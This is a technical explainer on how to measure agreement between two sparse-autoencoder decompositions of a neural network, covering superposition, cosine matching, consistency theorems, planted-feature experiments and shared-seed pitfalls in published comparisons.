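# How to measure agreement between two interpretability decompositions

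## What a decomposition is and why two of them are compared

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of internal parts that a person can understand. Much of this work starts from a decomposition, which rewrites the network's internal activity as a sum of many learned parts called features. One feature might be active on French text, another on the digits of a date. The training procedure that finds the features starts from random numbers, so two decompositions of the same network may contain different features. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how far two decompositions agree.

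### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. An image network may hold the same kind of list for each patch of a picture. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand dimensions in a current language model.

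In some layers each of these numbers is the output of one neuron, a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Reading such a layer one neuron at a time works badly when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its activity alone reveals little about the input.

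The residual stream of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has no neurons to read. It is a running total to which each layer adds its output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the individual numbers in this stream have no special status, because one could apply a random linear transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that come next, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every position.

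### Superposition

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small artificial networks. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with some overlap between directions. Because of this overlap, an active feature also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

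A case small enough to compute by hand, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use in their survey of the subject, has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If feature 2 is active with strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation vector is $2d_2$, or about $(-1,\ 1.73)$. The first neuron takes part in all three features and the second in two of them, so neither has a definite meaning on its own. We can still recover the strengths by taking the inner product of the activation vector with each direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and replacing negative answers with zero. The inner products are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$, which gives strengths of 0, 2 and 0, exactly matching the original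 ones.

If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation vector becomes $(1.5,\ 0.87)$, the inner products are $1.5$, $0$ and $-1.5$, and the same procedure returns 1.5, 0 and 0. It misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. If all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, so no method could tell this input from one with no active features.

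Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not overlap and no information is lost.

Some researchers now doubt that neurons are as hard to interpret as the usual account implies. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples of superposition and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues make a related case but grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output, as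 well as what makes it fire.

If they are right, researchers have less need for learned features in layers made of neurons. This does not apply to the residual stream, because it has no natural axes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-type compression there.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of many. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out the procedure: collect activation vectors from a language model, train the autoencoder on them, then interpret the features that result. Two equations describe the autoencoder. The first is the encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into codes:

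$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list with one number per feature, and each number is that feature's code, its strength on this input. The function $\sigma$ keeps most codes at zero. It may replace every negative value by zero (ReLU), as in the worked example, or keep only the $k$ largest values (TopK). The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the codes:

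$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has an encoder direction, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder direction determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The terms $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. The reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus a weighted sum of the decoder directions $d_i$, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. The procedure in the three-feature example is an SAE of this form, with both offsets set to zero and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ used as both encoder and decoder directions. In a trained SAE, a feature's two directions can differ.

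Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the consistency of SAE features, give the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. TopK autoencoders don't need the penalty because they limit the number of active features directly.

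This formula does not reward the autoencoder for finding the features that the network itself uses, if a definite set of them exists. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the learned units "latents" because they have not been shown to be the network's own features. In comparisons of decompositions, "feature" means a learned unit, and a decomposition's "dictionary" is its full set of decoder directions.

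The researcher also chooses the number of features in advance. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. This choice affects how broad each feature is. In feature splitting, one feature from one dictionary appears as several narrower features in another, usually a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three features in a dictionary eight times as wide.

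SAEs have several relatives:

- A transcoder rebuilds the output of a layer's block of neurons from that block's input; Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace computations in language models.
- A crosscoder has features that read from and write to several layers.
- Parameter decomposition splits the network's trained weights, instead of its activation vectors, into components that are each in use on few inputs.
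- Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the activation vectors vary along them, and so can never return more directions than there are dimensions.

Most of the evidence about agreement between decompositions concerns SAEs.

### Cosine similarity and the order of features

The most common way to compare two features is to measure the angle between their directions. Cosine similarity does this with the inner product, divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

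$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and $-1$ for opposite arrows. For $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the example, it is $-0.5$. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the result, which is sensible because doubling a decoder direction's length and halving its codes doesn't change what it adds to the activation vector.

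Some measures, including the one that Song and colleagues propose, take the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so vectors pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is harmless if codes can be negative, but a ReLU encoder produces no negative codes, so a feature that pushes the activation vector one way cannot replace one that pushes it the opposite way.

Cosine similarity compares two features, but it doesn't determine which two to compare. Principal components are ordered by variance, whereas SAE features have no natural order. Suppose that one run stores the directions of the example in the order $d_1, d_2, d_3$, and that a second run finds the same directions but stores them as $d_3, d_1, d_2$. Compared entry by entry, the two dictionaries have a cosine of $-0.5$ at every position, so they seem to have nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders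 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling the rows of the encoder, and the columns of the decoder to match, gives an autoencoder that computes the same function with the same features, although its weights may look very different. Any score for two whole dictionaries therefore depends on a rule for pairing their features, and the choice of rule can change the score.

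### Why agreement matters

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same network and the same data can learn different features when only the random seed for their starting weights changes. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of the features in a network. Some researchers have hoped to use such a list to check safety properties, for instance that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose observe that this hope seems to presuppose a unique decomposition for the SAE to find.

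Agreement between runs is evidence that a feature belongs to the network rather than being an accident of one run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat the usefulness of SAEs as depending on whether features reappear across runs. But Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that recurring features might still come from the method, if it produces them consistently. Two runs with the same loss function and training data share any bias these introduce, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence against random variation as the source of a feature than against a shared bias.

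Agreement between dictionaries also matters in practice. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, and a person or language model has to work out what each one responds to. Song and colleagues note that if features match across runs, researchers can carry the labels over instead of starting again. They make a similar point about steering, which changes a network's behaviour by altering the strength of a chosen feature, and unlearning, which tries to remove a piece of knowledge. Both assume a stable, well-defined target. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, since outsiders who receive only the dictionary and its labels cannot check the labels against the data. These uses need agreement about particular features, because a high average over a whole dictionary is little help to someone who wants to reuse one label and does not know whether its feature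 is among those that match.

Other claims compare features across networks. Bricken and colleagues call a feature universal if it forms in more than one model, and they care about universality because it bears on whether lessons from studying one model apply to others. Agreement is harder to measure in this case because separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system, so their decoder directions cannot be compared directly.

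### False replication and false failure

A similarity score can be misleadingly high or misleadingly low. False replication is a high score for decompositions that do not agree in the sense claimed. Suppose a researcher compares the three-feature dictionary from the example with three directions drawn at random in the same plane, pairing each random direction with the most similar of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. Since those are 120 degrees apart, every direction in the plane lies within 60 degrees of one of them, so no pair can score below 0.5, and the expected average is about 0.83. A researcher who did not know that the second dictionary was random might well report that the features had replicated. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem because a plane leaves so little room for directions to differ, but the same mistake is possible in any space if nobody works out what unrelated directions would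 score.

A false failure is a low score for decompositions that agree in the sense claimed. Suppose one run learns a single feature for French text, while another learns three, for French news, French dialogue and French recipes. If the three narrow directions are orthogonal and the broad direction is their average, the broad direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with each of them. A researcher who accepts only matches above 0.7 would report that the French feature did not replicate, although in both runs at least one feature activates whenever French text appears.

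That report is a false failure if the claim was that both decompositions represent French, but the low score is correct if the claim was that both runs find the same list of features.

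## Deciding what would count as agreement

The French example had no single right answer, because "the two decompositions agree" can mean at least five different things. They differ in which changes to a decomposition they ignore:

- The two runs have the same list of directions. They may store the features in a different order, and one run may have a longer decoder direction with proportionally smaller codes.
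- Groups of features span the same subspaces, where a subspace is everything that a group's directions can add up to. The directions inside a group may also differ by a rotation, or by any other invertible linear map (a mixing of the directions that one can undo). A whole dictionary usually spans the entire activation space, so this claim is informative only about smaller groups.
- Matched features are active on the same inputs. This concerns the codes alone, so the directions may differ by any invertible linear map of the whole activation space. If one stretches every activation vector and every decoder direction in the same way, and adjusts the encoder to compensate, all the codes stay as they were.
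- Editing matched features has the same effect on the network's output. The directions may differ in any respect that the later layers ignore.
- Matched features have the same description in words. This allows any difference too fine for the description to capture, such as the one between French news and French recipes if both labels read "French text".

### One pair of features, several verdicts

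Suppose two features in run A point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and run B has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\ 0.71)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we allow negative codes. Both pairs span the same plane, so the runs agree perfectly on the subspace. But they disagree on the directions, because each feature in A has an absolute cosine of only 0.71 with either feature in B.

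On the activation vector $(2, 0)$, run A has codes 2 and 0, while run B has codes 1.41 and $-1.41$, so the second feature is active only in run B. Removing the first feature leaves $(0, 0)$ in run A and $(1, -1)$ in run B, so the model's outputs will also differ unless the later layers map both vectors to the same output. Removing both features leaves $(0, 0)$ in either run.

Whether training favours one pair over the other depends on the data. If most inputs lie along A's directions, run A needs one active feature where run B needs two, so a sparsity penalty favours A. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions in the plane, neither pair is sparser, and the random seed determines which one training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar pattern in trained SAEs, where unstable features rarely reappear across seeds but the subspaces they span do.

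Two runs can also agree on directions but disagree on activity. If both runs have the same dictionary, containing all four directions, any vector in the plane has one code that uses A's pair and another that uses B's, and the two encoders may use different codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a dictionary has this kind of redundancy, then for any encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

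They also measured the gap on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Their TopK SAEs had 4,096 features, 40 of them active on each input, and differed only by seed. After one-to-one matching, the average absolute cosine between directions was 0.81. But of the features active in either run, only 40% were active in both, or roughly 23 of each run's 40. Some of this shortfall must come from pairs whose directions also match badly, since 0.81 is an average.

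Nelson and colleagues found a cleaner case in their artificial data, where two runs of an SAE that permits negative codes had an average cosine of 0.94 but an overlap in active features of only 49%. When they kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm for sparse codes, the overlap rose to 91%. The dictionaries were good enough to determine the codes, and most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

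In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) score feature directions and feature activity separately. When they made each feature's strength vary more from input to input, every type of SAE they tested got better at finding directions and worse at detecting when a feature was active. Comparing encoder directions can narrow the gap between agreement on direction and agreement on activity, because the encoder determines what a feature responds to. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same pair, and both cosines exceed 0.7.

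Codes can also agree when the directions look unrelated. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) discusses dictionaries learned from randomly compressed patches of photographs. The directions look like noise, but the codes correspond to those the same method finds for the uncompressed patches.

Features with more similar directions tend to get more similar descriptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of matched features from two runs and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair of descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The range above 0.58 covers both the rotated pair,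 at 0.71, and identical directions, so the average for that group does not show whether a 45-degree difference affects the description.

### Strong feature consistency

Song and colleagues concentrate on the claim about directions. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the matrices whose columns are the decoder directions of two runs. The runs have strong feature consistency if

$$A' = APD.$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries, which scales each column separately. The scaling factors may be negative, so opposite directions count as equivalent.

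The order and scale of the components don't affect the reconstruction, so no data can determine them. Whether the data determine the rest of the decomposition is an open question.

With more features than dimensions, infinitely many codes give the same activation vector. Sparsity can rule out all but one of them if the dictionary meets the spark condition. For any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active features each,

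$$Af = Af' \quad\text{implies}\quad f = f'.$$

The difference between two such codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The condition therefore amounts to requiring every set of up to $2k$ decoder directions to be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others.

The earlier dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart satisfies the condition for $k = 1$, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for $k = 2$, because three directions in a plane are never independent. For example, the codes $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ both give the vector $(1.5,\ 0.87)$. If negative entries were ruled out, each vector would have only one code with at most two nonzero entries, so the condition is stricter than a ReLU encoder requires.

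### When the data determine the dictionary

The spark condition concerns codes for a known dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Hillar and Sommer that covers the dictionary as well. For $d$ features, it states that there is a set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

sparse codes, called the witness set, with a useful property. Take the activation vectors that these codes generate. If two dictionaries that meet the spark condition both reproduce the vectors exactly, with at most $k$ active features each time, then the dictionaries are identical up to order and scale, and so are their codes.

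Samples from every combination of $k$ features reveal the subspace that each combination spans. Each feature's direction lies where the subspaces that include it intersect. For example, with $k = 2$, features 1 and 2 span one plane, features 1 and 3 span another, and the two planes share only the line along feature 1.

Song and colleagues turn this into three conditions for a TopK SAE:

- Every code has at most $k$ active features, which TopK ensures by design.
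- The reconstruction error is close to zero on data that contain the witness set.
- Decoding a sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code, at least approximately. They call this the round trip.

An exact round trip implies the spark condition. If two different codes gave the same activation vector, the encoder could return only one of them.

Researchers can measure reconstruction error and estimate round-trip error, but they cannot check that the data contain the witness set, because nobody observes the codes that generated a real network's activity, if such codes exist. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as an instance of the theorem.

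The guarantee seems far from applying to SAEs in practice. For 16 features with 3 active, the formula gives 940,800 samples. Hillar and Sommer show that if the samples are random, four from each of the 560 possible combinations are enough, or 2,240 in total. But an SAE with 4,096 features and 40 active has more than $10^{96}$ combinations, and Nelson and colleagues trained theirs on 512 million tokens. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

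The other conditions are also demanding. On activation vectors scaled to length 1, the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left a squared error of 0.17. The simple encoder from the three-feature example fails the round trip because it returned $(1.5, 0, 0)$ for the code $(2, 1, 0)$. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition directly is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for a large dictionary.

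Other theorems relax some of these assumptions but add others. Nelson and colleagues use a related condition that applies only to combinations of features that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same directions and codes if both meet this condition, both have low reconstruction error, and the data is varied enough. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown but assumes that their directions are almost perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery under extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one active feature.

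### Experiments with planted features

Song and colleagues tested the theory on artificial activation vectors built from a known dictionary of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions. They made each of the 50,000 vectors by picking 3 directions at random and adding them with normally distributed strengths. They then trained SAEs with 16 features on these vectors and measured recovery, the average absolute cosine between the SAE features and the dictionary directions after matching them one-to-one.

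TopK SAEs with the correct $k$ reached a recovery score of 0.97, while standard SAEs, which use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, reached 0.63. To measure agreement between runs, Song and colleagues compute the same score between two learned dictionaries and call it PW-MCC. This agreement followed recovery during training and ended at about the same value.

The TopK result fits the theorem, but the standard SAE's 0.63 is harder to interpret. Half of the planted strengths are negative and a ReLU cannot produce negative codes, which may explain part of the low score. The score also doesn't show that the SAE found most of the features, because in eight dimensions the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 with any given direction, though one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat.

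In a real network nobody knows the right number of features, so Song and colleagues also tried the wrong number, with 8 features active at a time:

| Planted features | SAE features | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

They attribute the gap in the top row to selection ambiguity. An SAE with more latents than it needs learns several near-copies of a planted feature, and different runs end up with different selections. The copies lower the agreement score only when the runs make different numbers of each. Suppose there are two planted features, X and Y, at right angles, and each SAE has four latents. One run learns X, X, X and Y, and the other learns X, Y, Y and Y. Both runs found both features, so each has a recovery of 1. One-to-one matching pairs an X with an X and a Y with a Y, but then has to pair the two remaining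 Xs with Ys, so the average similarity is only 0.5. This is a false failure if the claim was that both runs found the same planted features, although the two lists do differ.

With too few features, each run can represent only some of the planted directions, or blends of them, and different runs learn different subsets or blends. The two scores in the bottom row are not directly comparable, because recovery matches each learned feature to the closest of 800 candidates, while agreement uses only 80. Companion runs with the same dictionary sizes used 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the closest of 800 random directions to a given feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with it, so a recovery of 0.75 is a weak result.

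A single dictionary can be too wide for some features and too narrow for others. Song and colleagues sorted 800 planted features into ten groups, the most common of which appeared ten times as often as the rarest, and trained SAEs with 80 features. The number of SAE features that went to a group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as its 1.34th power. Common features are therefore more likely than rare ones to reappear across runs, and averaging agreement over the whole dictionary hides this difference.

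They also varied $k$ when the true number of active features was 8. Recovery peaked at $k = 8$ and fell faster below it than above. This does not test the theorem, because the vectors had only 8 dimensions, and any 8 independent directions can rebuild every such vector exactly.

Even the right width does not ensure recovery. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and gave every SAE the correct width:

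| Planted features | TopK recovery | ReLU recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

TopK's advantage in the small experiment therefore does not generalise. Choi and colleagues also built a method that searches for good codes on each input instead of computing them in one pass, and it recovered nearly everything in all 16 of their settings. So the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, but ordinary SAE training failed to use it.

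Good reconstruction does not reliably show that an SAE has recovered the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on data with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, matching the SAEs' width to the number of features. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

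Agreement between runs is a better sign of recovery. Across the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tried, its correlation with recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. They add that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs trained on language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. Their benchmark imitates this with 16,384 planted features and SAEs of width 4,096, and none of the five SAE types they tested fully recovered the features. If they are right about language models, we shouldn't expect strong feature consistency across a whole dictionary from current SAEs, though it may hold for common features.

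### Which agreement a claim needs

A low score for directions matters a great deal to some research claims and very little to others.

| Research claim | Agreement it needs | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The data and training method lead to one list of features | Same directions up to order and scale, and same activity | Same subspaces, which many different lists can span |
| A group of features occupies a reproducible part of the activation space | Same subspace for that group | A comparison of whole dictionaries, which usually span everything |
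| A label written for one run applies to a feature in another | Same activity on the same inputs | A high cosine between decoder directions |
| Two separately trained networks both have a feature for French | Same activity on the same inputs | Raw decoder cosines, because the networks' coordinates differ |
| Steering or unlearning will work equally well with either run | Same effect when edited, tested on the network's output | Similar directions or similar activity alone |
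| Two runs give the same overview of the topics a network handles | Same descriptions in words | Labels so general that unrelated features share them |

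## Making sure the two runs are independent

Agreement of any kind is evidence only if the two runs could have disagreed. If a researcher trains the same SAE twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the two dictionaries will be identical apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Every agreement score will be close to perfect, but the researcher will have learned nothing about the network. Published comparisons avoid this extreme, but in some of them the two runs share more than a reader would guess.

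### What can differ between runs

| What differs | What agreement would then support |
|---|---|
| Starting decoder weights | Training reaches these directions from different starting points |
| Starting encoder weights only | Little about decoder directions, because both runs begin with the same ones |
| Order of the training data | The features do not depend on which examples came early |
| Sample of data from one source | The features are not accidents of particular texts or images |
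| Source of the data | The features belong to the network and not to one collection of text |
| Width, sparsity or type of SAE | The features do not depend on these choices by the researcher |
| The network itself | Separately trained networks learn the same features |

In many training recipes the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so one seed sets both.

Studies of seed dependence usually change only the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung checked the code of Song and colleagues and found the same design.

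Lim and colleagues warn that using the same data order in both runs probably makes features easier to match, and they did not test whether the matches persist when the data is reshuffled. This bias weakens evidence that features recur, but failing to find matches despite it is stronger evidence that they don't. The partial overlap that Paulo and Belrose report would probably be even lower if the data order had differed too.

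### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out to make dictionaries reproducible by building them from the data. An ordinary SAE's decoder directions can point anywhere, but each direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. These averages form the convex hull of the data. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

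Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first ran k-means, which sorts the data into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, the centroid. They used 32,000 centroids. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Here each row of $D$ is a decoder direction, each row of $C$ is a centroid, and each row of $W$ holds the weights for one feature. The correction $\Lambda$, which the strict version omits, lets directions lie slightly outside the hull, up to a limit the researcher sets.

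On DINOv2, an image network, the version with the correction had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between runs after one-to-one matching, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs. It explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%.

The problem is that two archetypal runs have identical decoders at step 0, as Brzozowski and Chung point out. In the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so feature 1 starts as centroid 1, feature 2 as centroid 2, and so on. K-means always returns the same centroids when given the same data and seed. The runs differed in their starting encoder weights and data order, but the ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not share a starting decoder.

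Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between the finished runs, from stabilization, in which runs that start apart converge as they train. A score at the end of training cannot distinguish the two, and only stabilization shows that the data are driving training towards particular features.

To test for it, they recorded the distance between two runs throughout training. The distance is 1 minus the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over features. Their SAEs had 4,096 features, with 20 active at a time, and decomposed layer 6 of Pythia-160M:

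| SAE and starting point | Distance at step 0 | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | High | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal, both runs start at the centroids | 0 | About 0 |
| Archetypal, random starts | About 0.88 | About 0.35 |

Plotting the middle row gives a flat line at zero, because the runs never differed. The archetypal runs with random starts converged, but they ended about twice as far apart as the ordinary runs, even though they still shared one set of centroids.

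Brzozowski and Chung also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the centroid start without the hull constraint. This experiment used DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, and again Pythia-160M. The distances here are averages after one-to-one matching:

| SAE and starting point | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
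| Ordinary TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The common start produced more agreement without the constraint than with it. The constraint also hurt reconstruction on Pythia-160M, where the archetypal SAE explained 76% of the variance, compared with 94% for the ordinary SAE with random starts.

This is strong evidence against reading the original stability scores as convergence. The claim that the constraint slows convergence is less secure. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and did not vary the settings. Their trajectory experiment used 4,096 centroids where Fel and colleagues used 32,000, which probably made the hull smaller and the constraint tighter. Fifty million tokens is also early in training. In the Pythia-70M SAEs of Lim and colleagues, 15% of the features they could classify were stable at that point, and 76% were after a billion tokens. The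 two experiments also differ on how far archetypal runs drift from a common start on Pythia-160M (about 0 in one, 0.170 in the other), though they used different texts, training lengths and distance measures.

Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate objection about the chance level, which is that data with a large mean inflate cosines. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

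Other results in the original paper do not depend on comparing runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs about 82%. The Archetypal SAEs' features were also closer to the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart. Brzozowski and Chung made no claim about these gains and did not test whether the centroid start contributes to them.

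A fixed start makes sense for reproducing a dictionary so that its labels can be reused, but it can't show that the features come from the network rather than from the starting point.

Recording the whole trajectory also helps prevent the opposite mistake, stopping before the runs have converged. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stopped when reconstruction error levelled off would have wrongly reported that the runs failed to agree. However, more training does not make every feature reappear across runs. In the main TopK setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features still almost never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

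### The Gemma Scope seed

Downloaded SAEs can also share starting weights. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had positive results using one-to-one matching to align features between adjacent layers of these models, but Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

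If two SAEs have the same shape and are trained with the same seed, feature 500 in one layer will normally start with the same direction as feature 500 in the next. If neither direction moves far during training, the two features will match even if the network carries no such feature between the layers. The matches could still be real, because a direction in the residual stream may well persist from one layer to the next.

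A quick check for independence is to compare the indices of the matched features. If the two dictionaries were initialized independently, one-to-one matching should pair only about one feature, on average, with the feature at the same index, whatever the dictionary width. Hundreds of such pairs would be a clear sign that a shared initialization had influenced the matching. Retraining one of the SAEs with a new seed would then show how many matches remain.

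### TopK against L1

Differences in set-up probably also lie behind a direct conflict over which type of SAE is more stable. An L1 SAE is the standard ReLU type, with the sum of the codes as its penalty. Comparisons with TopK have given opposite answers:

| Source | Network | Measure | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | 81% | 52% |
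| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Paulo and Belrose's results agree with the top two rows. They found more overlap between runs for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes it easier for runs to reach different solutions.

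Dead features, which are active on almost no input, may explain part of the conflict. They get little training signal, so their directions can stay close to their random starting points. PW-MCC includes them in its average. Suppose 40% of features are dead and score 0.1 on average, while the live ones average 0.75. The overall average would then be 0.49, close to the L1 score on Pythia-160M, even though the live features agree fairly well.

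Song and colleagues found more dead features in their L1 SAEs than in their TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues probably had very few in their L1 SAEs, since only 0.3% of the features almost never reappeared. The share of dead features can vary greatly between networks even with identical settings, which may be why the answers in the table differ by network.

Dead features probably explain only part of the low stability. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k = 256$ in which 69% of features were dead and only 3.4% were stable. Counting only live features raised the stable share to about 16%, still far below the 64% they found at $k = 64$.

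Song and colleagues picked the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE. On Pythia-160M, these were the strongest L1 penalty and the smallest $k$ they tried, so a wider search could have changed either score.

Reconstruction quality does not seem to explain the L1 advantage on GPT-2. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, an L1 SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, but the L1 SAE still had more stable features (76% against 62%). This evidence is not enough to rank the two types in general. A fair test would require training both on several networks, at similar sparsity and reconstruction error, and scoring live features separately.

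### When the data matter more than the seed

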